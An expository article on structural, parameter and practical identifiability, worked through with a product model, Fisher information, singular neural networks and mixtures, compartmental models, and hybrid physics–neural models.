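# Structural and parameter identifiability in learning machines: what they mean and what they change in estimation and training

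## What does it mean for a parameter to be identifiable?

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, and its parameters are the numbers that select one member of the family. The parameters are identifiable if different values always select different distributions. If they are not identifiable, different values can select the same distribution, and we cannot determine from any amount of data which of those values is the true one. The mathematician Richard Bellman and the control theorist Karl Johan Åström introduced the related notion of structural identifiability for dynamical systems in 1970. Identifiability matters for machine learning because neural networks and mixture models generally lack it, while the standard theory of error bars, hypothesis tests and model selection assumes it.

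The smallest useful example has two parameters. Suppose a machine receives a number x and returns

y = abx + ε,

where ε is random noise from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). With a = 1 and b = 2, the output is 2x plus noise. With a = 2 and b = 1, it is also 2x plus noise. An observer may collect a billion pairs (x, y) and will still have no grounds for preferring (1, 2) to (2, 1), or to (4, ½), or to (−1, −2). The product ab is another matter. The slope of y against x estimates it, and more data make the estimate sharper. The experiment determines one number and the model has two.

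In general, θ stands for the whole list of parameters, here (a, b). A parametric model maps each allowed θ to a probability distribution P_θ over everything an observer can see. Two values θ and θ′ are observationally equivalent if P_θ = P_θ′. This definition goes back to *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950). Observational equivalence divides the parameter space into equivalence classes, each containing all the values that give the same distribution. In the product model, the class of (1, 2) is both branches of the hyperbola ab = 2. The values with ab = 0 form a class shaped like a cross, made of the two axes.

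A parameter value is globally identifiable if its class contains nothing else, and locally identifiable if some neighbourhood of it contains no other member of the class. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a sum of decaying exponentials, exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t), where θ₁ and θ₂ differ. Swapping the two rates leaves the curve unchanged, so they are not globally identifiable. They are still locally identifiable, because any small enough change to the rates alters the curve. In the product model, the parameters are not even locally identifiable, because every neighbourhood of (1, 2) contains other points on the same hyperbola, and (1.001, 2/1.001) is one nearby example.

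A single component, or any quantity computed from the parameters, is identifiable if it is constant on every equivalence class, as Plummer (2026) states in *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models*. The product ab meets this condition, but a, b and a/b do not. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) gives another example, an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at +μ and −μ, where μ is not identifiable but its absolute value is.

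All of this assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution. Koopmans and Reiersol stated that identification problems are for this reason not problems of statistical inference in the strict sense. Structural identifiability also assumes perfect data. A model is structurally identifiable if noise-free data would determine its parameters uniquely, for almost all parameter values, given the form of the model and the experiment. A parameter is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand determine it to a useful precision. Practical identifiability requires structural identifiability but does not follow from it. Some recent machine learning papers use the terms differently. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, reserve "structural identifiability" for recovering the hidden factors behind the data, and "statistical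 identifiability" for obtaining the same internal representation in every training run.

### Likelihood, divergence and the Fisher information matrix

The likelihood of θ is the probability (or probability density) that the model with that θ assigns to the data actually observed. The maximum likelihood estimator, or MLE, is the value of θ that makes it largest. For n observed pairs in the product model, and treating the inputs as given, the logarithm of the likelihood is

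log L(a, b) = constant − ½ Σ (yᵢ − abxᵢ)²,

so maximising it amounts to least squares. Only the product enters, and the maximum lies at ab = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ². Two observations, (1, 2.1) and (2, 3.9), give 9.9/5 = 1.98. Every point on the hyperbola ab = 1.98 is then a maximum likelihood estimate. Further data will shift the hyperbola towards the true product and will never shorten it.

A second tool measures how far apart two parameter values are in their observable effects. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from θ to θ′ is

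K(θ, θ′) = E_θ[log p(z | θ) − log p(z | θ′)],

where z stands for one observation, p is its density and E_θ denotes the average over data from P_θ. It is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when the two distributions coincide. Observationally equivalent values are therefore those at divergence zero. In the product model the divergence between (a, b) and (a′, b′) works out to ½E[x²](ab − a′b′)², which vanishes for (1, 2) and (2, 1), as it should.

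The Fisher information matrix describes the same thing at close range. Take the gradient of the log-likelihood of a single observation, form its outer product with itself, and average:

G(θ) = E_θ[∇log p(z | θ) ∇log p(z | θ)ᵀ].

For a small step δ, the divergence is K(θ, θ + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀG(θ)δ, so G is the curvature of the divergence at its minimum. *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) gives a short derivation. A step with δᵀGδ = 0 leaves the distribution unchanged to first order.

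For the product model the calculation is short. The derivative of −½(y − abx)² with respect to a is (y − abx)bx, which is εbx at the true parameters. The derivative with respect to b is εax. Since ε² averages to one and ε is independent of x,

G(a, b) = E[x²] × ( b², ab ; ab, a² ),

with a semicolon between the rows. The determinant is proportional to b²a² − (ab)² = 0, so the matrix has no inverse. Its rank is one, except at a = b = 0, where it is zero. At (1, 2) the rows are (4, 2) and (2, 1), times E[x²]. The direction (2, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 5E[x²], and it is the direction in which the product ab changes fastest. The direction (1, −2) has eigenvalue zero and runs along the hyperbola. *Flat oceans* (2026) arrives at the same flat direction from the other side, by differentiating the path (eᵗa, e⁻ᵗb), along which the product stays fixed.

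Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that under regularity conditions a parameter is locally identifiable exactly when its information matrix G is invertible, and rank tests for identifiability build on this result. In the classical theory, the MLE from n observations also has covariance of approximately G⁻¹/n, which is undefined when G is not invertible. Statisticians therefore call a model regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher information matrix is invertible at every parameter value, and singular otherwise. *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation* (2024) lists finite mixtures, hidden Markov models, factor models and neural networks as singular.

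### A one-unit network and a two-component mixture

The product model is easy to make identifiable by setting c = ab and estimating c. The same fix does not readily work for many learning machines, because their Fisher matrix is invertible at most parameter values and singular only at special ones. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) analyzed two small models of this kind in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*.

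One is a neural network with a single hidden unit,

y = v tanh(w·x) + ε.

The input x is now a list of m numbers, w is a list of m weights, and w·x is the weighted sum. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, with tanh(0) = 0, and the number v scales the result. If either v or w is zero, the output is pure noise whatever the value of the other. Amari and colleagues call the set of these parameter values the critical set, and all of it forms one equivalence class.

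The Fisher matrix loses rank on the critical set. For a regression model with standard normal noise, the matrix is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, where f is the mean output. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) uses the same form. In the one-unit network, the derivative of f with respect to v is tanh(w·x), and the derivative with respect to w is v(1 − tanh²(w·x))x. Off the critical set, these m + 1 functions are linearly independent and the matrix is invertible, provided the inputs have a density over all m dimensions. At v = 0, all m derivatives with respect to w vanish, and the rank drops from m + 1 to 1, or to 0 if w is also zero. At w = 0 with v non-zero, only the derivative with respect to v vanishes, and the rank drops by one.

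The other model is a Gaussian mixture with two components,

p(x) = vψ(x − μ₁) + (1 − v)ψ(x − μ₂),

where ψ is the standard normal density and v lies between 0 and 1. It describes a population of two groups, in proportions v and 1 − v, whose measurements centre on μ₁ and μ₂. The mixture collapses to a single normal distribution if μ₁ = μ₂, and then v is arbitrary. It also collapses if v = 0, which leaves μ₁ arbitrary, or if v = 1, which leaves μ₂ arbitrary. One equation covers all three cases and defines the critical set:

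v(1 − v)(μ₁ − μ₂) = 0.

The critical set contains one equivalence class for each possible centre μ₀ of the single normal distribution. Each class consists of three lines in the three-dimensional parameter space: μ₁ = μ₂ = μ₀ with any v; v = 0 and μ₂ = μ₀ with any μ₁; and v = 1 and μ₁ = μ₀ with any μ₂. Amari and colleagues treat each class as a single point, which turns the parameter space into the space of distributions and reduces the critical set from surfaces to a single line.

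The mixture also shows why Rothenberg's theorem needs its conditions. When the two means are equal and v lies strictly between 0 and 1, the three-by-three Fisher matrix has rank one, so two directions are flat. Changing v leaves the distribution exactly as it was. Moving the means apart while holding the overall mean fixed does change the distribution, but in the expansion by Amari and colleagues the change begins with the square of the gap μ₂ − μ₁, and the Fisher matrix captures only first-order effects. With equal weights and a gap of 0.5, the divergence between the mixture and a single normal distribution is about 0.001. Shifting both means together by 0.5 produces a divergence of 0.125. A flat direction of the Fisher matrix is thus a reason to suspect non-identifiability, but it does not prove it at points where the rank suddenly changes.

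### Copies, continuous families and the critical set

Some non-uniqueness comes only from relabelling. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the parameters (w, v) and (−w, −v) give the same network. In the mixture, the two components can be exchanged, so (v, μ₁, μ₂) = (0.3, 0, 2) and (0.7, 2, 0) describe the same population. A single layer of h tanh units allows h! orderings and 2ʰ choices of sign, which gives about 3.7 billion equivalent settings for ten units. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) cites a 1992 theorem by Héctor Sussmann that such swaps and sign flips generate the entire equivalence class when the network has no superfluous units. These equivalent settings are separated from one another, so they don't affect local identifiability, and a convention such as μ₁ < μ₂ will usually select one of them.

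The product model has a more serious defect, because nearly every parameter value belongs to a continuous family of equivalent values. The model is parameter-redundant, meaning that fewer parameters can express it exactly. Networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), have the same defect. For any positive c, max(0, cz) equals c·max(0, z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that this rescaling depends on the shape of ReLU and fails for tanh, whereas permuting units preserves the output with any activation function.

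Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have much larger families of equivalent parameters. Their attention layers compare pieces of text through the product of two weight matrices, the query and key matrices. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes how one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and adjust the key matrix so that the product stays the same. In an attention head of dimension 64, this gives 64² = 4,096 independent directions in which the parameters can move. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages* (da Silva, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) finds the same freedom in low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a large network, stored as a product of two thin matrices. Because of this freedom, combining models by averaging their parameters can change the product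 even when the originals agree on it. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 1) both have product 2, but their average, (1.5, 1.5), has product 2.25.

The continuous families in the tanh network and the mixture exist only on the critical set. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) treats symmetries that come from surplus units separately from permutations, rescalings and sign flips, for the related reason that the first kind exists only when the network has a surplus unit. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution land on the critical set with probability zero, so a check at random values would not detect these families, and a definition of identifiability that covers "almost all" parameter values excludes the set by design.

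The critical set still matters in practice. An analyst who fits two components to data from a single normal distribution has an overfitted model, one with more components than the truth requires. The parameter values that reproduce the true distribution then lie on the critical set. This situation is common because analysts seldom know the right number of components or hidden units beforehand.

### Recovering parameters and predicting well

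A prediction depends on the parameters only through the distribution they produce. The parameters (1, 2) and (2, 1) therefore give the same forecast of y for every x. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) notes that maximum likelihood with unlimited data can produce a model observationally equivalent to the true one. Such a model is enough for forecasting under the same conditions, but not for a biologist who wants to interpret the parameter a as a reaction rate.

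The same contrast appears in a milder, practical form. Preston and colleagues consider the function 1 + 1/θ, which equals 1.01 at θ = 100 and 1.005 at θ = 200. Noisy measurements will hardly distinguish these two values of θ, but a user who needs only the function's value loses almost nothing. They warn, however, that a parameter that hardly matters under the conditions of the original data can become critical when somebody applies the model elsewhere.

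How far one can trust such predictions depends on why the parameters are equivalent. *Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models* (2007) distinguishes models with a redundant specification from models whose data are too poor to separate the parameters. Collinear regression, which Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, treat as a standard case, is of the second kind. If y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε and x₁ = x₂ in every observation, only the sum β₁ + β₂ is identifiable, so the coefficients (3, 0) and (0, 3) fit equally well. But at a new point with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first pair predicts 3 and the second predicts 0. In the product model, equivalent parameters give the same prediction for every x, so no new input can distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues make a corresponding distinction for neural networks, between transformations that preserve the output on all inputs and those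 that preserve it only on a given batch of data.

Two machines that make exactly the same predictions can make different ones after the same change to a single parameter. If we add 1 to a, the machine that started with (1, 2) returns 4x plus noise, while the machine that started with (2, 1) returns 3x plus noise.

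## What did Bellman and Åström mean by structural identifiability?

Structural identifiability began as a question about systems that investigators can observe only from outside. In *On Structural Identifiability*, Bellman and Åström (1970) asked how much measurements of a system's inputs and outputs reveal about its internal structure, and which experiments determine its internal couplings uniquely. They paid particular attention to compartmental models, which biologists use to describe how a substance moves through the body. In a typical experiment, a physician injects a labelled dose into the blood and takes blood samples over several hours. The couplings are the rates at which the substance moves between blood and tissue. Nobody samples the tissue, so even perfectly accurate blood samples may not determine these rates.

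Åström summarised the definition the same year in *System Identification*, a survey written with the engineer Pieter Eykhoff (Åström and Eykhoff, 1970). The survey starts from a formulation by Lotfi Zadeh, in which an identification problem consists of a class of models, a class of input signals and a criterion. The criterion is usually a loss function that compares the model's output with that of the real process, and the task is to find the model with the smallest loss. Bellman and Åström called a class of models identifiable if this minimisation has a unique solution. When the data are free of noise and the class contains the true model, the smallest loss is zero, so uniqueness means that no other parameter value reproduces the output. As worded, the requirement is global, though later authors also use the weaker, local version.

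Whyte, in *Model structures and structural identifiability*, defines a structure as a collection of models that share the same equations and differ in their parameter values. The investigator chooses the number of compartments and which of them exchange material before the analysis, which concerns only the rates. The analysis cannot reveal a missing compartment because it assumes that the structure is correct.

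### The equations of a compartmental model

A compartment is a store of material, such as the blood or an organ. In the usual notation, kᵢⱼ is the rate constant for transfer from compartment j to compartment i, and k₀ⱼ is the rate constant for loss from compartment j to the outside. Each flow is proportional to the amount in the compartment it leaves. For two compartments holding amounts x₁ and x₂, with an input u into compartment 1, conservation of mass gives

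ẋ₁ = −(k₀₁ + k₂₁)x₁ + k₁₂x₂ + u,

ẋ₂ = k₂₁x₁ − (k₀₂ + k₁₂)x₂,

where a dot denotes the rate of change over time. The investigator measures compartment 1, so the output is y = x₁.

These equations are a case of the linear state-space form

ẋ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx.

The vector x is the state, which here lists the two amounts. The matrix A contains the rates, B describes where the input enters, and C describes what the investigator measures. In the example,

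A = ( −(k₀₁ + k₂₁), k₁₂ ; k₂₁, −(k₀₂ + k₁₂) ), B = ( 1 ; 0 ), C = ( 1, 0 ).

B and C are known and A contains four unknown rates.

### The transfer-function method

The most direct test uses the Laplace transform, which replaces a function of time f(t) with a function of a new variable s, F(s) = ∫₀^∞ f(t)e^(−st) dt. For a system that starts empty, the transform turns differentiation into multiplication by s. The state equation becomes sX = AX + BU, and solving it for X gives

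Y(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B U(s).

The factor in front of U(s) is the transfer function. It contains everything that input-output measurements can reveal about a linear system that starts empty. For the two-compartment model it is

H(s) = (s + k₀₂ + k₁₂) / [s² + (k₀₁ + k₂₁ + k₀₂ + k₁₂)s + (k₀₁ + k₂₁)(k₀₂ + k₁₂) − k₁₂k₂₁].

We then cancel any factors common to the numerator and denominator, and scale the fraction so that the highest power of s in the denominator has coefficient 1. Two transfer functions in this form are equal exactly when their coefficients agree. The coefficients are therefore an exhaustive summary of the model, a list of functions of the parameters that fully determines its observable behaviour. The numerator gives k₀₂ + k₁₂. Subtracting this from the coefficient of s in the denominator gives k₀₁ + k₂₁. With both sums known, the denominator's constant term gives the product k₁₂k₂₁.

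It remains to ask which rates produce the same coefficients. There are three equations for four unknowns, and the solution is not unique. Take (k₀₁, k₂₁, k₁₂, k₀₂) = (1, 2, 3, 1). The two sums are 3 and 4, and the product is 6. The rates (1.5, 1.5, 4, 0) give the same three numbers. In both cases H(s) = (s + 4)/(s² + 7s + 6), and a unit dose at time zero produces

y(t) = 0.6e⁻ᵗ + 0.4e⁻⁶ᵗ.

The solutions form a curve, (3 − r, r, 6/r, 4 − 6/r), where r is the value of k₂₁. Because no rate can be negative, r must lie between 1.5 and 3. None of the rates is identifiable, but the data confine each to an interval.

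Outside knowledge can remove the ambiguity. If the substance can leave the body only from compartment 1, then k₀₂ = 0, which gives k₁₂ = 4, then k₂₁ = 6/4 = 1.5 and k₀₁ = 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. *Identifiability results for several classes of linear compartment models* (2014) generalises this approach by proving that an "identifiable cycle model" becomes locally identifiable when it is changed to have exactly one leak.

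Some parameters can be identifiable in a model that is not identifiable as a whole. Whyte analyses a chain of three compartments in which the substance starts in the middle and the investigator measures one end. The model has six parameters (five rates and the unknown starting amount), but the transfer function has only five coefficients. Infinitely many sets of parameter values fit, but k₂₃, the rate from the unmeasured end back to the middle, is the same in all of them because it equals the ratio of the two numerator coefficients.

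### The similarity-transformation method

A second method generates the equivalent models directly, by describing the hidden state in different coordinates. Jacquez and Greif (1985), in *Numerical Parameter Identifiability and Estimability*, credit Berman and Schoenfeld with the first attack on the identifiability problem for compartmental models, which used this method. If T is an invertible matrix and x = Tx̃, the equations for the new state x̃ have the matrices T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B and CT, and the output is the same for every input.

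Most choices of T produce equations that no longer describe the compartmental model, so the investigator keeps only those consistent with what is known about it. The input must enter as before, so T⁻¹B = B. The measurement must be the same, so CT = C. T⁻¹AT must have the form of a compartmental matrix, with zeros where the model requires them and no negative rates. If the identity matrix is the only T that meets these conditions, the parameters are globally identifiable.

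In the two-compartment model, the conditions on B and C fix the first column and the first row of T, which leaves

T = ( 1, 0 ; 0, c )

with one free number c. The transformed matrix has the same diagonal as A, while k₁₂ becomes ck₁₂ and k₂₁ becomes k₂₁/c. The losses k₀₁ and k₀₂ adjust to keep the diagonal sums constant. Starting from (1, 2, 3, 1), the value c = 4/3 gives (1.5, 1.5, 4, 0), the same alternative as before. The calculation also explains the ambiguity. Since nobody measures compartment 2, its contents have no fixed scale, and one can shrink them by a quarter if the return rate rises by a third to compensate. Setting k₀₂ = 0 in both models forces c = 1.

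The method finds every equivalent model only if the system is controllable and observable. A system is controllable if a suitable input can bring its state to any value, and observable if the output determines the state once the parameters are known. Travis and Haddock (1981), in *On Structural Identification*, state that a system with both properties is identifiable exactly when no other admissible system is algebraically equivalent to it, meaning related to it by such a matrix T. Cobelli and Romanin-Jacur (1975), in *Structural identifiability of strongly connected biological compartmental systems*, had already based an identifiability criterion on these two properties. The properties do not guarantee identifiability, since the model with rates (1, 2, 3, 1) has both and its rates are not identifiable.

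Amounts and rates in compartmental models cannot be negative, but the standard theory allows any real numbers. Van den Hof (1995), in *Structural identifiability*, derived conditions for such positive systems. In the example, positivity restricts c to values between 2/3 and 4/3. Whyte prefers the transfer-function method for compartmental models partly because it also works when controllability or observability fails. Both methods get harder to apply as the number of compartments grows.

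### "For almost all parameter values"

The model with k₀₂ = 0 is structurally identifiable, but some parameter values are exceptions. If k₂₁ is also zero, nothing reaches compartment 2. The numerator and denominator then share a factor, the transfer function reduces to 1/(s + k₀₁), and k₁₂ could have any value. Jacquez and Greif allow for such cases by requiring uniqueness for "almost any solution", which means everywhere except on a set of measure zero, which has no volume in the parameter space, just as a line has no area in a plane.

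The qualification deliberately excludes exceptional parameter values, just as it excludes the critical set of a tanh network. Preston and colleagues instead define structural identifiability at a particular parameter value, so each exceptional value can be assessed separately.

The number of solutions can also change between regions that both have positive volume, and then no "almost all" statement describes the whole parameter space. Jacquez and Greif give an example in which material flows from compartment 1 to compartment 2 and never returns. The dose enters compartment 1 and the investigator measures compartment 2. The transfer function is

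H(s) = k₂₁ / [(s + k₀₁ + k₂₁)(s + k₀₂)].

The numerator determines k₂₁. The denominator determines the total outflow rates of the two compartments, k₀₁ + k₂₁ and k₀₂, but not which rate belongs to which compartment. In the order (k₂₁, k₀₁, k₀₂), the parameters (1, 0.5, 2) give outflow rates of 1.5 and 2, and (1, 1, 1.5) give the same rates swapped, so the output is identical. For (1, 2, 0.5), the outflow rates are 3 and 0.5, and swapping them would require k₀₁ = −0.5, which is impossible. The parameters are therefore locally identifiable almost everywhere but globally identifiable only in part of the parameter space.

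The two solutions coincide when the two outflow rates are equal. Jacquez and Greif point out that the linearised equations then have a zero determinant, although the original equations have a single solution.

### A model together with an experiment

Jacquez and Greif object to the phrase "system identifiability" because an identifiability result always concerns one model and a specified set of experiments. They show this by changing what the investigator measures in the model with four rates, while the dose always enters compartment 1.

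| Compartment measured | What the output determines | Identifiable rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | k₀₁ + k₂₁; k₀₂ + k₁₂; k₁₂k₂₁ | none |
| 2 | k₂₁; the sum of all four rates; (k₀₁ + k₂₁)(k₀₂ + k₁₂) − k₁₂k₂₁ | k₂₁ |
| both | all of the above | all four |

With measurements of compartment 2 only, the rates (k₀₁, k₂₁, k₁₂, k₀₂) = (1, 2, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 3, 0) give the same output. Measurements of compartment 1 would distinguish them, because k₀₁ + k₂₁ is 3 in the first set and 4 in the second.

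Jacquez and Greif also simulated these experiments, using 50 noise-free data points and computing how strongly the estimated rates would be correlated. When they measured only compartment 1, every correlation was +1 or −1, so a change in any rate could be offset completely by changes in the others. Measuring both compartments made all the rates identifiable, but one pair still had a correlation of −0.95, so those two rates would be hard to estimate separately from noisy data. They call this a problem of estimability, and it now falls under practical identifiability.

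To separate the model from the experiment, they sort parameters into three kinds. Structural parameters belong to the model, like the four rates. Experimental parameters come from the experimental procedure. For example, if an instrument records the concentration x₁/V instead of the amount x₁, the unknown volume V is an experimental parameter. Observational parameters are the combinations that the output determines uniquely, such as the coefficients of the transfer function. The identifiability problem is to decide whether the observational parameters determine the structural and experimental ones. In the concentration example, the initial concentration determines V if the dose is known. Otherwise, it determines only the ratio of dose to volume.

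The form of the input can affect identifiability as much as the choice of measurement. Ju and Handschin (1997), in *Identifiability of load models*, studied models of how the power drawn by electrical equipment responds to changes in voltage. In one model, the response to a sudden voltage step determines only one number, which depends on two unknown parameters. The response to a gradual ramp determines two numbers, which makes the parameters identifiable. Chappell (2016), in *Structural identifiability*, accounts for this by calling parameter values indistinguishable only if they give the same output for every admissible input. Adding admissible inputs can therefore make more parameters identifiable, but never fewer.

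### The dispute over definitions

Control engineers were already using the word "identifiable" in another sense. Åström and Eykhoff report that in 1965 Åström and Bohlin had called a system identifiable if its estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as data accumulate. That definition concerns an estimator and noisy data, while the 1970 definition involves neither. By 1980 the literature contained a series of "point-counterpoint" notes about the terms. DiStefano and Cobelli (1980), in *On parameter and structural identifiability*, blamed the confusion on the lack of a unified set of definitions and proposed such a set for deterministic models.

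Their definitions rest on an extended model that they called the "constrained structure". Ju and Handschin write such a structure out in full. It contains the state equations, the measurement equations, the initial state, the observation interval, and every independent equation or inequality that the investigator knows beforehand. They then judge each parameter separately, by counting the values compatible with the whole structure:

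- A parameter is uniquely identifiable if there is exactly one such value.
- It is locally identifiable if the values are countable, and non-uniquely identifiable if there is more than one.
- It is unidentifiable if there are infinitely many values, or none. There are usually none when the model is too simple for the real system, as when an engineer fits a first-order model to a second-order process.
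- It is interval identifiable if there are infinitely many values but the structure confines them between finite bounds.
- It is quasi-identifiable if that interval is narrow enough for the purpose at hand.

Under these definitions, parameter identifiability is a property of a single parameter, and "structural" describes why a parameter is unidentifiable. Ju and Handschin call a parameter structurally unidentifiable if the form of the model is the cause, and input unidentifiable if the form of the input is. In the two-compartment model, each rate is interval identifiable if the only constraints are that rates cannot be negative. Adding the constraint k₀₂ = 0 makes the other rates uniquely identifiable.

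Ju and Handschin also give a numerical example, a simple induction motor model in which only the product of the inertia constant and the critical slip affects the output. They used a genetic algorithm to find one good fit and then searched for other parameter values with the same error. The inertia constants they found ranged from 852 to 1,835, while the product stayed between about 112.6 and 114.8. This is a failure of structural identifiability, so changing the voltage signal would not fix it.

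The inconsistency persisted after the new definitions. Whyte notes that some authors write "structurally a priori identifiable" and others "deterministic identifiability", and that participants at a later American Institute of Mathematics workshop still found that key definitions conflicted.

### Identifiable parameters and unmeasured states

DiStefano and Cobelli also showed that an investigator cannot always reconstruct the unmeasured states of an identifiable model. For example, in the one-way model above, the parameters (1, 0.5, 2) and (1, 1, 1.5) are both locally identifiable and produce the same measurements in compartment 2. After a unit dose, however, the amount in compartment 1 is e^(−1.5t) under the first set and e^(−2t) under the second. At t = 1 these amounts are 0.22 and 0.14.

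Even when a model's parameters are globally identifiable, the measurements may not determine the amount in every compartment. Suppose material moves from compartment 1 to compartment 2 at rate k₂₁ and stays there, and the investigator measures only compartment 1. The decay of the dose in compartment 1 determines k₂₁ uniquely. But if compartment 2 already held an unknown amount, its total remains unknown because that initial amount never affects the measurements.

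The difficulty is serious in medicine, where models are often meant to predict a concentration in tissue that nobody can sample. *Parameter and structural identifiability concepts and ambiguities* warns that such predictions can be inherently ambiguous, and that it is not easy to tell when they are. Whyte cites a related case from Cox and Huber, who found two parameter vectors that predicted a patient's observed counts of malignant cells equally well but gave substantially different counts for the period after the patient's exposure to carcinogens was reduced.

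Current software therefore assesses states as well as parameters. An example in SciML's *Identifiability of Differential Models (Local and Global)* has four state variables, but the investigator measures only x₁. The program labels x₄ globally identifiable, and x₂ and x₃ not identifiable at all.

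## How was the idea carried over to learning machines?

Structural identifiability entered machine learning through models that contain both neural network weights and parameters with a meaning outside the model. A rate constant in a compartmental model has such a meaning, so a biologist has reason to ask whether an experiment determines it, whereas a single weight in an ordinary neural network usually has none. Yang, Hu and Cournède (2008), in *Structural Identifiability of Generalized Constraint Neural Network Models for Nonlinear Regression*, studied neural networks joined to equations that the modeller already knows. They argued that identifiability becomes essential once a learning machine has physically interpretable parameters.

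In *Determining structural identifiability of parameter learning machines*, Ran and Hu (2014) call a model a parameter learning machine if a finite list of numbers specifies it. This definition covers compartmental models, neural networks of fixed size and mixtures with a fixed number of components. Ran and Hu extended earlier results for models with a single output to models with several outputs, general probability models and differential equations. They also proposed rank tests for identifiability, but Cole (2015), in *Reply to determining structural identifiability of parameter learning machines*, showed that such tests generally establish only local identifiability. In 2017 Ran and Hu reviewed the wider field, including its links to optimisation, information geometry and Bayesian inference.

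The 2008 and 2014 papers both describe a learning machine in two ways. In the deterministic view, the machine is a function y = f(x, θ), and θ is identifiable if no other value gives the same function. In the stochastic view, f(x, θ) is the mean of a distribution p(y | x, θ), and θ is identifiable if no other value gives the same distribution.

### What changes in the move from control theory

Bellman and Åström's definition left noise out. On the stochastic view noise is part of the model, and it can carry information about the parameters. Suppose that in the product model the size of the noise also depends on b:

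y = abx + bε.

The deterministic view uses only the mean, abx, so it cannot distinguish (1, 2) from (2, 1). But the variance of y around its mean is 4 in one case and 1 in the other, so the two distributions differ. Only the sign remains ambiguous, since (1, 2) and (−1, −2) give the same mean and variance.

Control engineers also choose the input. Miao, Xia and colleagues (2011), in *On Identifiability of Nonlinear ODE Models and Applications in Viral Dynamics*, explain that structural analysis presupposes a "persistently exciting" input, one varied enough for the output to reveal the parameters. A learning machine more often has to make do with the inputs that happen to occur, and their distribution takes the place of the designed experiment. If the noise is standard normal and does not depend on θ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two parameter values is

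K(θ, θ′) = ½ E_x[(f(x, θ) − f(x, θ′))²],

where E_x is the average over the input distribution. It is zero exactly when the two functions agree on almost all the inputs that occur. They may disagree anywhere else. Take the model y = a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x) + ε. If every input is positive, b has no effect on the data and is not identifiable, however many observations there are. Some negative inputs would make it identifiable.

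Zero divergence also replaces equality of outputs as the test of equivalence. This change is necessary for models like the Gaussian mixture, which has no input and whose output varies between draws even when the parameters are fixed.

The terms in use now rest on different assumptions:

| Notion | What it assumes | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Structural identifiability | The right form of model, a specified experiment and ideal, noise-free data | Would these data determine the parameters uniquely, for almost all parameter values? |
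| Parameter identifiability | The right family of distributions and complete knowledge of the true one, noise included | Does any other parameter value give the same distribution as this one? |
| Practical identifiability | The right form of model and the finite, noisy data at hand | Do these data determine the parameter to a useful precision? |

Ran and Hu call a property structural if it holds for all admissible parameter values, which is stricter than definitions that require it only for almost all values. A tanh network with a free output weight has a critical set, which is enough for it to fail the stricter requirement.

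### Physical models joined to neural networks

Engineers build hybrid models because their equations are often right but incomplete. An equation for a spring may omit friction, and a neural network can learn the missing part from data. Ran and Hu describe such a model as a "knowledge-driven" submodel and a "data-driven" submodel joined by a coupling operation such as addition. They warn that the coupling can make parameters unidentifiable even when each submodel is identifiable on its own.

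Addition is enough to show this. Let

y = kx + g(x) + ε,

where k is a physical constant and g is a flexible network. Without g, the slope of y against x determines k. Without kx, the average of y at each x determines the function g. With both terms present, the data determine only their sum. The pair k = 3, g(x) = sin x gives the same sum as k = 1, g(x) = 2x + sin x, and a suitable g exists for every other value of k.

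Whether the equivalence is exact depends on the network. ReLU units can produce a straight line exactly, because x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). A finite sum of tanh units is bounded, so it cannot equal a straight line everywhere, and k is then structurally identifiable as the slope of the output at very large x. This helps little in practice, because 100·tanh(x/100) differs from x by less than 0.00004 between −1 and 1, and few experiments could detect the difference.

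A common remedy is to prefer the smallest g that fits, so that the physical term accounts for as much of the data as possible. This makes the answer unique but not necessarily correct. Suppose the true relationship is y = 3x + x³, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The g with the smallest mean square is x³ − 0.6x, which gives k = 3.6 instead of 3 because a straight line can fit part of x³ on that interval.

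In other cases the physical model is ambiguous even without a network. *Beyond Convergence* (Sameni, 2023) used a standard model of walking, in which springy legs of stiffness k and resting length ℓ₀ carry a body of mass m. Sameni simulated a million 15-second walks and trained a network with seven layers of 50 units to estimate all three parameters from the position of the body's centre of mass. Training converged normally. On new walks the network estimated leg length accurately, but its estimates of mass and stiffness scattered widely.

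The equations of motion explain this result. Dividing them by m leaves only ℓ₀ and the ratio k/m, so a 60 kg walker with a leg stiffness of 8,000 newtons per metre moves exactly like a 75 kg walker with a stiffness of 10,000. Both lie within the ranges that Sameni simulated. A second network, trained to estimate leg length and the ratio, recovered the ratio accurately. A larger network or another million walks would not separate mass from stiffness, but weighing the walker would, because k can be calculated from m and the ratio.

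### Recovering functions as well as numbers

In a universal differential equation, a neural network or another flexible function replaces an unknown term. Different network weights can produce the same function, so Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, ask whether the data determine the function itself. They call this functional identifiability.

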